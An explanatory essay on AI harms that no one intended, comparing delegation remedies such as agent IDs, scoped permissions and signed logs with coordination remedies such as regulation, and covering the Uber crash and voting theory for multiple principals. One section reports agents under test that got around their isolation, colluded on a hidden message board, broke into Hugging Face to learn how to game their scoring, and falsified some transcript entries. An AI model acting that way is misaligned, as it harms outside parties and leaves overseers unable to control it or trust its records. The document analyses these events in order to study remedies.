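# Better Delegation or Better Coordination: Remedies for AI Harms That No One Intended

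## Two explanations of harm without a culprit

Harm from artificial intelligence (AI) often has an obvious culprit, such as a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write convincing emails or a company that sells a product it knows to be faulty. But AI can also cause harm that nobody intended, without anyone misusing a system. The events then trace back to a number of people and machines that each did something fairly ordinary. Researchers in AI safety and policy explain such harm in two main ways, which imply different remedies.

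One explanation is that people delegate badly to AI systems. *Delegation* means giving an AI system a task and some authority to act on behalf of a person or organisation, called its *principal*. It matters more as companies deploy *AI agents*, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for such agents, traces past incidents to tools that let agents take irreversible actions, such as sending an email, executing code or changing a database. If bad delegation is the cause, people need *delegation remedies*, which make AI systems do what their principals want or show who authorised what the systems did. These remedies include identifiable agents, traceable authority, oversight by all affected parties and human approval.

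The other explanation is that competition rewards risky choices. A company that stops to test its system may lose customers to one that does not, and a government may fear falling behind a rival state in the same way. A *coordination remedy* uses rules, costs or agreements to change the incentives of many competing actors. Examples are regulation, liability, technical standards, control of computing power and treaties.

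### Misuse, accident and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an early statement of the competition explanation, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the common practice of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse means using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious aims, such as making fake videos to disrupt politics. Accidents happen when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies aimed at that step: ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on plainly dangerous technology, and punishment for the guilty.

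The causes often reach much further back. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the European railway system before the First World War, which worked as designed. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, its interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped to widen a war that came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty.

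Explanations based on misuse or accidents assume that changing one agent would make the harm much less likely. The malicious person could have had other motives or no access to the technology, or the engineer could have been more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective assumes that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same after any such change. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. *Structural risk* is therefore risk that comes from the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use AI, and that changing one actor's behaviour would barely reduce.

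AI and its surroundings affect each other. If better data processing by AI let one state find another's hidden nuclear missiles, even a defensively minded government might feel pressed to strike first in a crisis, and the war that followed could be fought without AI weapons. Surroundings also affect how people build AI, as when a firm trades safety for speed because it fears its rivals.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at risks, including accidents and misuse, rather than as a third category alongside them. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. It is more useful to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into misuse, malfunctions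 and systemic risks from widespread deployment, but warns that a single risk may fall into more than one of these categories. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) adds feedback loops, in which AI and its social surroundings make each other worse.

Incentives go wrong most easily where there is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about AI risk and found that the actors they held responsible for dealing with the risks differed from the people they judged most vulnerable. According to the study, the experts' ratings are consistent with responsible actors facing competitive pressure against precaution while others bear the harm. The ratings are informed opinion about incentives, not a measurement of them. There is even less evidence about AI agents in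 particular. In March 2026, *How are AI agents used?* described their structural risks as mostly theoretical.

### The Uber crash

The standard example is the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe replied that the car had detected Herzberg early enough to brake, but engineers had deliberately turned off the emergency brake. They wrote that the engineers worried an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

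This matches what Business Insider reported in 2018 after speaking with seven current and former employees. Uber's unit lagged behind its rivals, and its leaders feared for their highly paid jobs. In November 2017 its product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. But they said they were doing this for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre could endanger other road users, and in a real emergency the operator should already have taken over.

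The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came out nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article and complicates the story further. It describes two separate braking systems. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank commands from two sources. Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept changing her label between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each time it dropped the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. It did not register an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. A built-in delay then suppressed braking for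 one second without alerting the operator, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms might cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

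There were technical and safety reasons on record for disabling both brakes, and only unnamed employees connect the decision to the demonstration ride. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the familiar account that engineers disabled the brake to please the boss. Pressure is easier to see in how Uber staffed its tests and measured progress. Some months before the crash, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one, which let it log more miles without hiring more people. According to Business Insider, Uber later conceded that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives".

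The crash does not fit the definition of structural risk neatly either. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid or soften it. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its factory brake alone prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber found a way to keep Volvo's brake available while its own software drove. Uber could thus have lowered this risk a great deal without anyone else's consent. The structural perspective helps explain why it had not, and why a different operator in the same seat might also have become inattentive, which the NTSB calls a typical effect of complacency about automation.

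Criminal liability fell only on the operator, the person at the last step. An Arizona prosecutor found Uber not criminally liable, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023).

### From one human and one system to many

The delegation explanation draws its vocabulary largely from a technical research agenda on how AI might lead to human extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) treats the relation between people and AI systems as delegation and classifies it by the number of human stakeholders, then the number of systems. In single/single delegation, one stakeholder relies on one system, as when a traveller has an assistant book a flight. In single/multi delegation, one stakeholder relies on several systems. In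 multi/single delegation, several stakeholders share one system, and in multi/multi delegation, several stakeholders rely on several systems. An institution can count as a single stakeholder if it is organised well enough that a system could treat it as one person. It is an open question when institutions meet this condition, and Uber's unit, where some engineers were aghast at the product team's priorities, would be a hard case.

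Successful delegation, on this view, depends on three human abilities:

- *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do.
- *Instruction* is the ability to convey to the system what it should do.
- *Control* is the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for example by shutting the system down.

In the Uber car, control came down to one person's hands near the steering wheel.

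Much of the technical safety research at the time focused on the single/single case, with one stakeholder and one AI system, and in particular on *one-to-one alignment*, which means that an AI system tries to do what its own principal wants. Critch and Krueger doubt that a powerful system would stay in that case for long. They expect more stakeholders because outsiders will want a share in controlling a system whose actions matter so much. Its creators may also disagree about how to use it, especially if they never settled the question because they did not expect to succeed. They expect more systems because the creators can earn money by selling copies, and rival research groups that see what the system can do will have strong reasons to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this argument the multiplicity thesis.

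Whether this is dangerous depends on how well people coordinate once they have such systems. The Montreal Protocol gives some reason for optimism, since states signed this treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. One reason for pessimism is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which competing trading algorithms sent the US stock market into a sudden plunge. Critch and Krueger decline to predict which example will prove the better guide, and argue only that it is wise to work out solutions for many humans and many systems before anyone urgently needs them.

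When many people and many systems are involved, it is hard to say who is accountable for the result. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, build their classification of society-wide harms from AI around this difficulty, asking whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. The first question in their decision tree is whether a unified group, such as a company or a military, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If so, further questions separate creators who expected no great impact, those who expected a benign one, those who foresaw harm and went ahead, and those who intended harm, whether as criminals or on behalf of a state. If not, the harm falls under "diffusion of responsibility".

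In their fictional example of diffusion, a free algorithm uses public and purchasable data to predict whether a person will be arrested within a year. Employers use it to screen applicants, and police use it to decide whom to investigate. People who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. The police then arrest more of the unemployed, and news of those arrests goes into the next round of predictions. A court could identify every employer and police force involved without breaking the cycle. Critch and Russell expect that some harmful interactions among companies will be ones that no single company is responsible for preventing, or even able to notice.

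### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a more extreme story of this type, which combines the two explanations. Technology companies release software that assists managers and soon does most of their work. Firms that automate less fall behind, so nearly all of them automate. The most automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs no outside input. Goods become abundant and cheap, which makes harm hard to prove in court. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, and in time even the boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that the companies no longer do, human life depends on their facilities and nobody can shut them down.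 The companies gradually use up land, water and air that people need but machines do not.

Critch then retells the story with some changes. Engineers lose their work before managers do, or banks automate to keep pace, whereas in the first version the companies abandoned them. The ending stays the same. Critch calls such a pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process*. It is robust because it tends to continue when someone disturbs one part of it, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who carries out which step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Any of them may lead, and one who wanders off will rejoin the rest. Keeping one friend away from the restaurant can be harder than persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere. Critch suspects the same is true of some dangerous processes, and that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough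 to stop them.

Critch gives two causal accounts of the disaster. In the agent-focused account, many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part but none being the primary cause. The remedy is to ensure that every agent has a strong enough preference against pushing humans aside. In the agent-agnostic account, competitive pressure to produce more led to processes that excluded people, first from control and then from existence. The remedy is to reduce that pressure to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch considers the accounts compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the human body, and calls both kinds of remedy "valuable, complementary, and arguably necessary".

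The story is limited evidence, partly because it is fiction and partly because it doesn't separate failed delegation from competition. The companies' real objectives lie in large, opaque networks of parameters that training tuned to produce profitable business practice. Delegation has therefore already failed in the story, and a reader cannot tell how much of the outcome is due to that failure and how much to competition. Alignment researchers dispute whether the web could form at all if every system did what its principal wanted.

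### Two tests

We can separate the explanations with two tests, each of which supposes that one problem is solved and examines how a remedy affects the other.

*Test A:* if principals want caution, does the remedy make their AI systems deliver it?

*Test B:* if AI systems obey perfectly, does the remedy change what principals order?

A remedy may pass both tests, or neither. If Uber's managers had wanted caution above all, software that kept the record of Herzberg's movement each time it relabelled her would have helped them get it. Uber made that change after the crash and also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. Both changes pass Test A, but they fail Test B, because a manager who wants more miles and smoother rides would still want them.

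In the final 1.2 seconds, the software followed its designers' instructions exactly. It suppressed braking for one second, then sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. Following the instructions more closely would not have saved anyone at that point, because the instructions themselves needed to be different. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and that the state have experts evaluate the plan before granting a testing permit. If the experts can really refuse, a company has a reason to order a safer design, and the measure passes Test B.

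Both tests apply to the second operator, whom Uber restored after the crash. A second operator makes a cautious company's testing safer. But a company that restores the operator voluntarily can remove them again when mileage begins to matter more, unless something outside the company penalizes it for doing so. Even a penalty may not be enough. The engineers who turned off hard braking wrote that they did so for safety. If they meant it, a penalty for recklessness would not have changed their decision, because they did not think they were being reckless.

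## The case for better delegation: knowing which AI agent acted, and for whom

A manager who gives an employee a job usually gives them some authority to do it and holds them responsible for the result. People who give jobs to AI agents often grant the authority without settling who is responsible. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind try to fix this. They define intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does a task. These decisions also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, set each party's role and limits, make the intent clear and give the parties grounds to trust each other. Current software for teams of agents tends only to divide up the work.

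The gap matters more as chains of agents grow longer. A person asks agent A for something, A passes part of it to agent B, and B passes a smaller part to agent C. The person may not know that C exists, and C may have little information about what the person wanted. If something goes wrong, responsibility is diffused in the way Critch and Russell describe.

Tomašev and colleagues use a term from research on human organisations to explain how harm spreads along such a chain. A subordinate's *zone of indifference* is the range of instructions they carry out without thinking. For today's AI agents, safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and an agent complies unless a request clearly breaks a rule. Suppose someone asks an assistant to free up space in a company's shared storage. The assistant tells a second agent to remove files that nobody has opened for a year,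 and the second agent tells a third to delete a list of folders. One folder holds contracts that the company must keep by law, but no agent stops to ask about it because an instruction to delete a folder doesn't clearly break a rule.

One proposed remedy is *dynamic cognitive friction*. Agents would learn to notice when a request is permissible but unclear in context, then question the sender or ask a person to confirm it.

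Tomašev and colleagues also propose *liability firebreaks*, which are contract terms that stop responsibility from becoming diluted along a chain of delegation. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that agents further down the chain do, which in effect insures the user against their failures, or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Irreversible actions need stricter firebreaks, so sending an email would need a stricter one than drafting it. An AI agent cannot pay damages, so in practice the company behind it would have to accept the liability.

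These remedies are appealing partly because a firm can adopt them without waiting for its rivals. If it limits what its agents can spend, it protects its own money whatever other firms do.

### From identifier to revocation

Firebreaks work only if someone can later establish which agent did what, and on whose authority. This requires *agent identity*, a verifiable identifier that ties an AI agent to a responsible person or organisation. Agent identity is part of an *accountability infrastructure*, the shared identifiers, permissions, logs and means of revocation that let people trace an action and hold someone responsible for it.

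The first step is to issue an identifier. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving one to each *instance* of an AI system, which for a chatbot is roughly one user's chat session. The model's name is not enough, because two sessions with the same model can behave differently if their users give different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. Chan and colleagues compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that particular plane's maintenance history. They could use an agent's ID to look up its safety documentation, its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created it or that it created.

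Anyone who receives an ID needs to know that nobody altered it on the way, that its stated author issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Existing technology can do much of this. Encrypted connections guard against alteration, digital signatures show who issued the ID, and standards exist for attaching a signed record to a particular piece of output. But a genuine ID can still contain wrong information. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its safety documentation, so a genuine ID linking to that documentation would have given outdated information.

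The identifier then has to lead to a legal person (a human or an organisation that can sign contracts and pay damages). This might be the *deployer* (the company that runs the AI system) or the deployer's customer. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching the user's own identity only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent interacts with critical infrastructure. Perhaps only government authorities should be able to see that identity.

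Next, the principal grants permissions. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents hold standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. In fields such as healthcare, an agent would receive permission only when needed and lose it when the task ends. Permissions can also limit operations, so that an agent may read certain rows of a database but not change them.

An agent that hands over part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part requires, a rule Tomašev and colleagues call *privilege attenuation*. It prevents an attacker who takes over an agent at the end of a chain from gaining the permissions of the agents before it. Because an agent may be good at its own job but a poor judge of other agents, a further rule can limit which permissions it may pass on or require an outside check first.

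The agents also have to keep logs. The person at the start of the chain cannot watch every agent, and B may not want to show A which suppliers it uses. So B checks C's work, signs a short report on it and sends the report to A with its own results. A then checks B's work and the signed evidence that B checked C's. Because A depends on the quality of B's checks, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify them.

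Chan and colleagues make only modest claims about how much such records would add. They imagine a user whose agent sets up several others to make scam phone calls. The police could follow the IDs back from the callers to the original agent and its user. But they might be able to do the same with the callers' internet addresses, so the IDs might only save them time.

Finally, someone must be able to revoke permissions. If an agent behaves suspiciously, Tomašev and colleagues want the system to immediately cancel its permissions along the whole delegation chain. A website can already cancel the access it gave an agent, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. With a common ID, several websites could report the same agent to its deployer, who could shut it down.

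### A 1,000-dollar budget

Suppose a firm lets its agent A spend up to $1,000 on office supplies. A lets agent B, run by a purchasing service, spend up to $200 of that on orders from one supplier. B orders paper for $120 and lets agent C, run by a payment company, make a single payment of $120 to the supplier.

To keep total spending within $1,000, the system has to subtract whatever an agent passes on from that agent's own limit, as well as narrowing the permissions at each step. Otherwise, A could give B $200 and still spend its full $1,000, and the two could spend $1,200 between them. Subtracting leaves A with $800, B with $80 and C with $120. The system also has to mark C's permission as used after the first payment, or C could pay twice.

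Now C receives a forged message that the supplier has changed banks, and it pays the $120 to a fraudster. C's permission named the supplier but gave no account number, so the bank let the payment through. If all parties sign their permissions and messages, they are in the following positions:

| Party | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, which operates A | A authorised purchases from one supplier only, up to $200 | Whether B or C made the mistake, until it sees their logs |
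| The purchasing service, which operates B | B allowed one payment of $120, to the supplier | That it checked where the money went, unless B's signed report covers the account |
| The payment company, which operates C | C had a valid permission and received a message with new bank details | That the message came from the supplier |
| The supplier | The message does not carry its signature | That none of its staff helped the fraudster |

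Under the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, each party claims from the party it has a contract with. The firm has no contract with the payment company, so it claims its $120 from the purchasing service, which cannot avoid liability by blaming a subcontractor. The purchasing service then claims from the payment company, whose agent trusted an unsigned message. A firebreak at B would have settled the matter in advance. Either the purchasing service would have guaranteed whatever C did, or B would have asked the firm before involving C.

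Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines what could happen without this machinery. A purchasing agent runs on an existing account with broad permissions, and within two weeks it has placed orders beyond its authority and changed suppliers' bank details. No specific person is responsible for the agent, and investigators have only scattered chat records and tool logs.

The records help less when every agent stays within its permissions. If A had misread the request and bought the wrong paper from the right supplier, every signature would be valid, and the firm would learn only that its own agent had made the mistake.

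### Standards still in the making

Institutions have only begun to build ways to identify AI agents and the people they act for. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues). Much of it consists of questions to industry, including how an organisation can give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do, how agents can keep tamper-proof logs, and how an organisation can trace an agent's action back to a human's authorisation.

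NIST is considering building on existing standards, including OAuth, which lets people give one piece of software limited access to another. The project covers agents inside businesses and other organisations. At first, it excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, the ones a supplier or a bank would most want to identify.

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans a project to demonstrate how organisations can identify agents and control their access, and in October 2026 it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and three colleagues. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in to websites, told NIST that agents expect detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing. The US government itself has no unified system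 for identifying AI agents across its agencies, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is at a similar stage. Its 127th meeting, in San Francisco, included an exploratory session on how to trace delegation among agents. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that a joint session of two working groups discussed a basic ambiguity in OAuth, whose identifiers do not always distinguish a piece of software from one running instance of it. According to NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, an article on an industry website, OAuth's methods for letting one party act for another also do not fully cover a chain like the one in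 the office-supplies example, in which A delegates to B and B then calls on C.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses signed "mandates" to record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. A mandate helps establish whether the user agreed to a purchase, but not whether the agent chose well.

Such standards can spread without a law. Chan and colleagues point to HTTPS, the system of certificates that lets a browser confirm it has reached the genuine website. No central body enforced it, but it became normal because browser makers, search engines and others pushed for it, and because browser warnings put visitors off websites without it. Banks and large companies could put similar pressure on agents without IDs.

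### Tricked agents, copies and privacy

C had genuine permission and still paid the wrong person. Security researchers call a program a *confused deputy* when an outsider tricks it into misusing its valid authority. In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) makes the related point that a website can use an ID to find out which agent is requesting access, but not whether to grant it.

Supporters of delegation remedies can reply that narrow permissions limit the damage. The fraudster got $120 and could not have got $1,000. This reply is weaker when someone splits a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces and gives them to different agents. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the intent may then become visible only when someone puts the results together.

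IDs may also fail to link copies to the original. When a user asks a chatbot to regenerate an answer, Chan and colleagues count the result as a new instance, and the deployer can link its ID to that of the original. But if the user pastes an old conversation into a new session, the deployer may not notice the connection. People who run AI systems on their own computers have no deployer to issue IDs. Tomašev and colleagues add that one attacker could create many seemingly unrelated agents to manipulate reputation scores or auctions.

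Counting the copies is sometimes unnecessary, as when the payment system accepts C's permission only once. In other cases, a service can refuse agents that have no ID. Chan and colleagues hesitate to recommend this as a general rule, because IDs bring their own burdens and risks. They favour limited experiments in which a service might slow down agents without IDs but would still admit them. Admitting them protects people who have good reasons not to use an ID, but it also lets in agents whose users want to hide.

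One of those good reasons is privacy. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A website that sees only the search learns little. But if several services can link an agent's activities to each other and to its user, someone could work out what the user wants and why. Chan and colleagues also worry that governments could force deployers to reveal who uses particular systems.

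Better design can reduce this risk. Flanagan points out that a service can often check that an agent has authority without learning who granted it, and Chan and colleagues suggest showing different parts of an ID to different parties. But somebody must be able to find the responsible person after serious harm, and whoever has that ability can abuse it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper led by Chan, adds that criminals could steal IDs, or use them to target particular agents and their users. A stolen ID could put an innocent person under suspicion, so Chan and colleagues say that investigators should probably not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

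A record also deters nobody unless it can lead to a penalty. Tomašev and colleagues accept that in a competitive market, agents may have an incentive to skip expensive safety checks to beat others on price or speed. They conclude that an outside authority must require certain checks, for instance in financial transactions and the handling of health data. Identity and logs can pass Test A, because a cautious principal can use them to keep agents within limits, but they fail Test B until someone imposes penalties for what they reveal.

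### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible, and had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI's software would score their work, so that they could fool it.

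Investigators could reconstruct much of who gave work to whom. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They found that one agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that came from this agent, directly or through others.

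But the records had weaknesses that would affect any scheme based on logs. The agents had chosen their own names, and one picked its name to distinguish itself from another agent with the same task. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, although METR saw only small-scale tests. A small part of the activity was missing from the data. The investigators also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A signature on a log would show which agent wrote it, but not whether the agent told the truth. Accountability therefore needs some records that the agents cannot alter.

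The incident supports only part of the delegation explanation. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for an attack, and the agents that handed out the work had no authority over Hugging Face to pass on. A system that checked permissions at every hand-over could have blocked these assignments for that reason. But according to METR, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, so they were not simply passing on requests without scrutiny. They joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers. More reflection would probably not have stopped them, so the zone of indifference explains little here. Enforced limits might have stopped them, but OpenAI had already meant to isolate the agents, and they found a way around the isolation.

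The agents were clearly OpenAI's, but that did not settle what OpenAI should answer for. The seven questions OpenAI and METR agreed on for the investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training or whether the planned repairs would help. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

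The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to go further and examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would fix the cause. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to OpenAI's terms and suggested that the law may have to force companies to give investigators the kind of access the NTSB has. After the Uber crash, that access let the NTSB investigate much more than who was driving.

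## Oversight by several principals with different interests

Signatures and logs can show on whose authority an AI agent acted, but they help less when several people have a claim to direct the agent and want different things from it. A bank's chatbot, for example, runs on another company's model, follows the bank's instructions and answers the bank's customers. A regulator may limit what it can say about loans, and the chatbot's advice may affect people who never use it, such as a borrower's guarantor. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, counts developers, users, regulators and affected people among a system's possible principals. LaCroix argues that because their values often conflict, it is useful to ask for whom a system is aligned and what is sacrificed to align it.

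*Multi-principal oversight* means that several people or groups with different interests direct or check the same AI system. AI developers already practise a limited form of it. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic names three principals for its Claude models: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Claude should also give weight to the interests of third parties, but they are not principals. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artefacts it examined, but those affected rarely received notice or had a way to challenge what the agent did.

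An AI assistant can fail to serve a principal's interests even when it recognises that principal. A shop may want its assistant to recommend sponsored products, while the customer wants the best one. In the experiments in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), ten open-source models recommended the sponsored option 46.9% of the time on average. The rate fell to 1.0% when the user also asked for a comparison, so whose interest prevailed depended on how the user phrased the request.

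### A fast plan and a careful plan

Suppose a firm asks an AI system to plan deliveries to a new warehouse. Under the fast plan, lorries drive through a residential street at night. Under the careful plan, they take a longer route by day. The numbers show what each plan is worth to each group:

| | Board | Customers | Neighbours | Total without neighbours | Total with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
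| Fast plan | 10 | 6 | −12 | 16 | 4 |
| Careful plan | 7 | 6 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

A system with perfect one-to-one alignment to the board chooses the fast plan. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the neighbours' loss is an externality.

One way to settle such conflicts is to rank the principals' instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that gives each instruction from OpenAI, developers and users a level of authority. Some hard rules, such as those against helping to build a bomb, apply to everyone, while other rules are defaults that developers or users can change. OpenAI doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging moral questions for everyone. A ranking is also predictable and doesn't require measuring anyone's gains or losses. But it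 helps only those who are on the list. The neighbours aren't on it and don't write the hard rules, so if the board ranks first, the fast plan wins unless a hard rule happens to forbid it.

Another design combines the interests in a weighted sum. The system chooses the action $a$ that gives the highest value of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i U_i(a)$$

where $U_i(a)$ is what the action is worth to principal $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that principal's interests. With equal weights, the fast plan wins by 16 to 13 if the system leaves the neighbours out and loses by 4 to 13 if it counts them. They do not even need equal weight. If the board and customers each have a weight of 1, the careful plan wins as soon as the neighbours' weight exceeds one quarter. The formula itself does not determine the weights, or how to compare a board's profit with a neighbour's sleep. A stricter alternative looks only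 at whoever does worst. It also selects the careful plan, since 0 is better than −12.

A vote avoids these measurements but ignores how much each party would gain or lose. The board votes for the fast plan, the neighbours vote for the careful one, and the customers don't mind. The vote is tied, even though the neighbours would lose four times as much from the fast plan as the board would gain.

Bargaining can take the size of gains and losses into account. Suppose the numbers represent money. If the firm needs the neighbours' consent, it cannot afford to buy it, because the fast plan brings the board only 3 more and costs the neighbours 12. If the firm needs no consent, the neighbours could pay it between 3 and 12 to choose the careful plan. Both cases lead to the careful plan, but the neighbours have to pay for it only if they have no right to refuse the fast one. In practice, a street full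 of neighbours may struggle to organise and collect the money.

A veto gives the neighbours this right to refuse. It protects them without requiring anyone to estimate their loss, but they can also use it when that loss is small. If their loss from the lorries were only 1, the fast plan would score 15 against 13, and the neighbours could still block it or demand a high price for their consent. Limiting the veto to serious harms would help, but somebody would then have to decide which harms are serious.

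### What voting cannot do

Majority voting is fairly straightforward with two plans, but with three or more, the majority's preferences can form a circle. Suppose one voter ranks three plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every plan loses to another.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. Arrow's theorem concerns methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. It rules out any method that meets all of the following conditions:

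- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

A weighted sum avoids Arrow's result because it uses the size of each party's gains and losses as well as how each party ranks the options. But the system has to learn those sizes from people who may exaggerate. If the board claims the fast plan is worth 20 to it, that plan wins 14 to 13, even with the neighbours included.

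Voting has a similar problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when three or more outcomes are possible, every voting method will in some situations reward a voter for lying about their preferences, unless the method lets one voter decide alone.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies this result to AI. In an assistance game, a robot tries to help a human but must infer the human's preferences from their behaviour. When there are several humans, the robot tries to maximise the sum, or some other combination, of their interests, and each human has a reason to mislead it. In one simulation, two people showed a robot how to move around a grid. The person the researchers studied did best by being honest when the two people's preferences overlapped, but did better by taking a misleading path when their preferences diverged.

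A follow-up with the same main title by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) gives a real example. In 2016, pranksters took less than a day to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist remarks, partly by feeding it extreme messages. As a partial remedy, the follow-up suggests learning from choices that affect the people making them. In a vote among three people on three options, the share of cases open to manipulation fell from one third to one ninth when voters also had to live with the option they had demonstrated.

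The remedy suits people who work alongside a system, because they lose something if they give a misleading demonstration. It is harder to apply to the neighbours, who take no part in the deliveries and can only report how much the noise bothers them.

### When principals disagree about the facts

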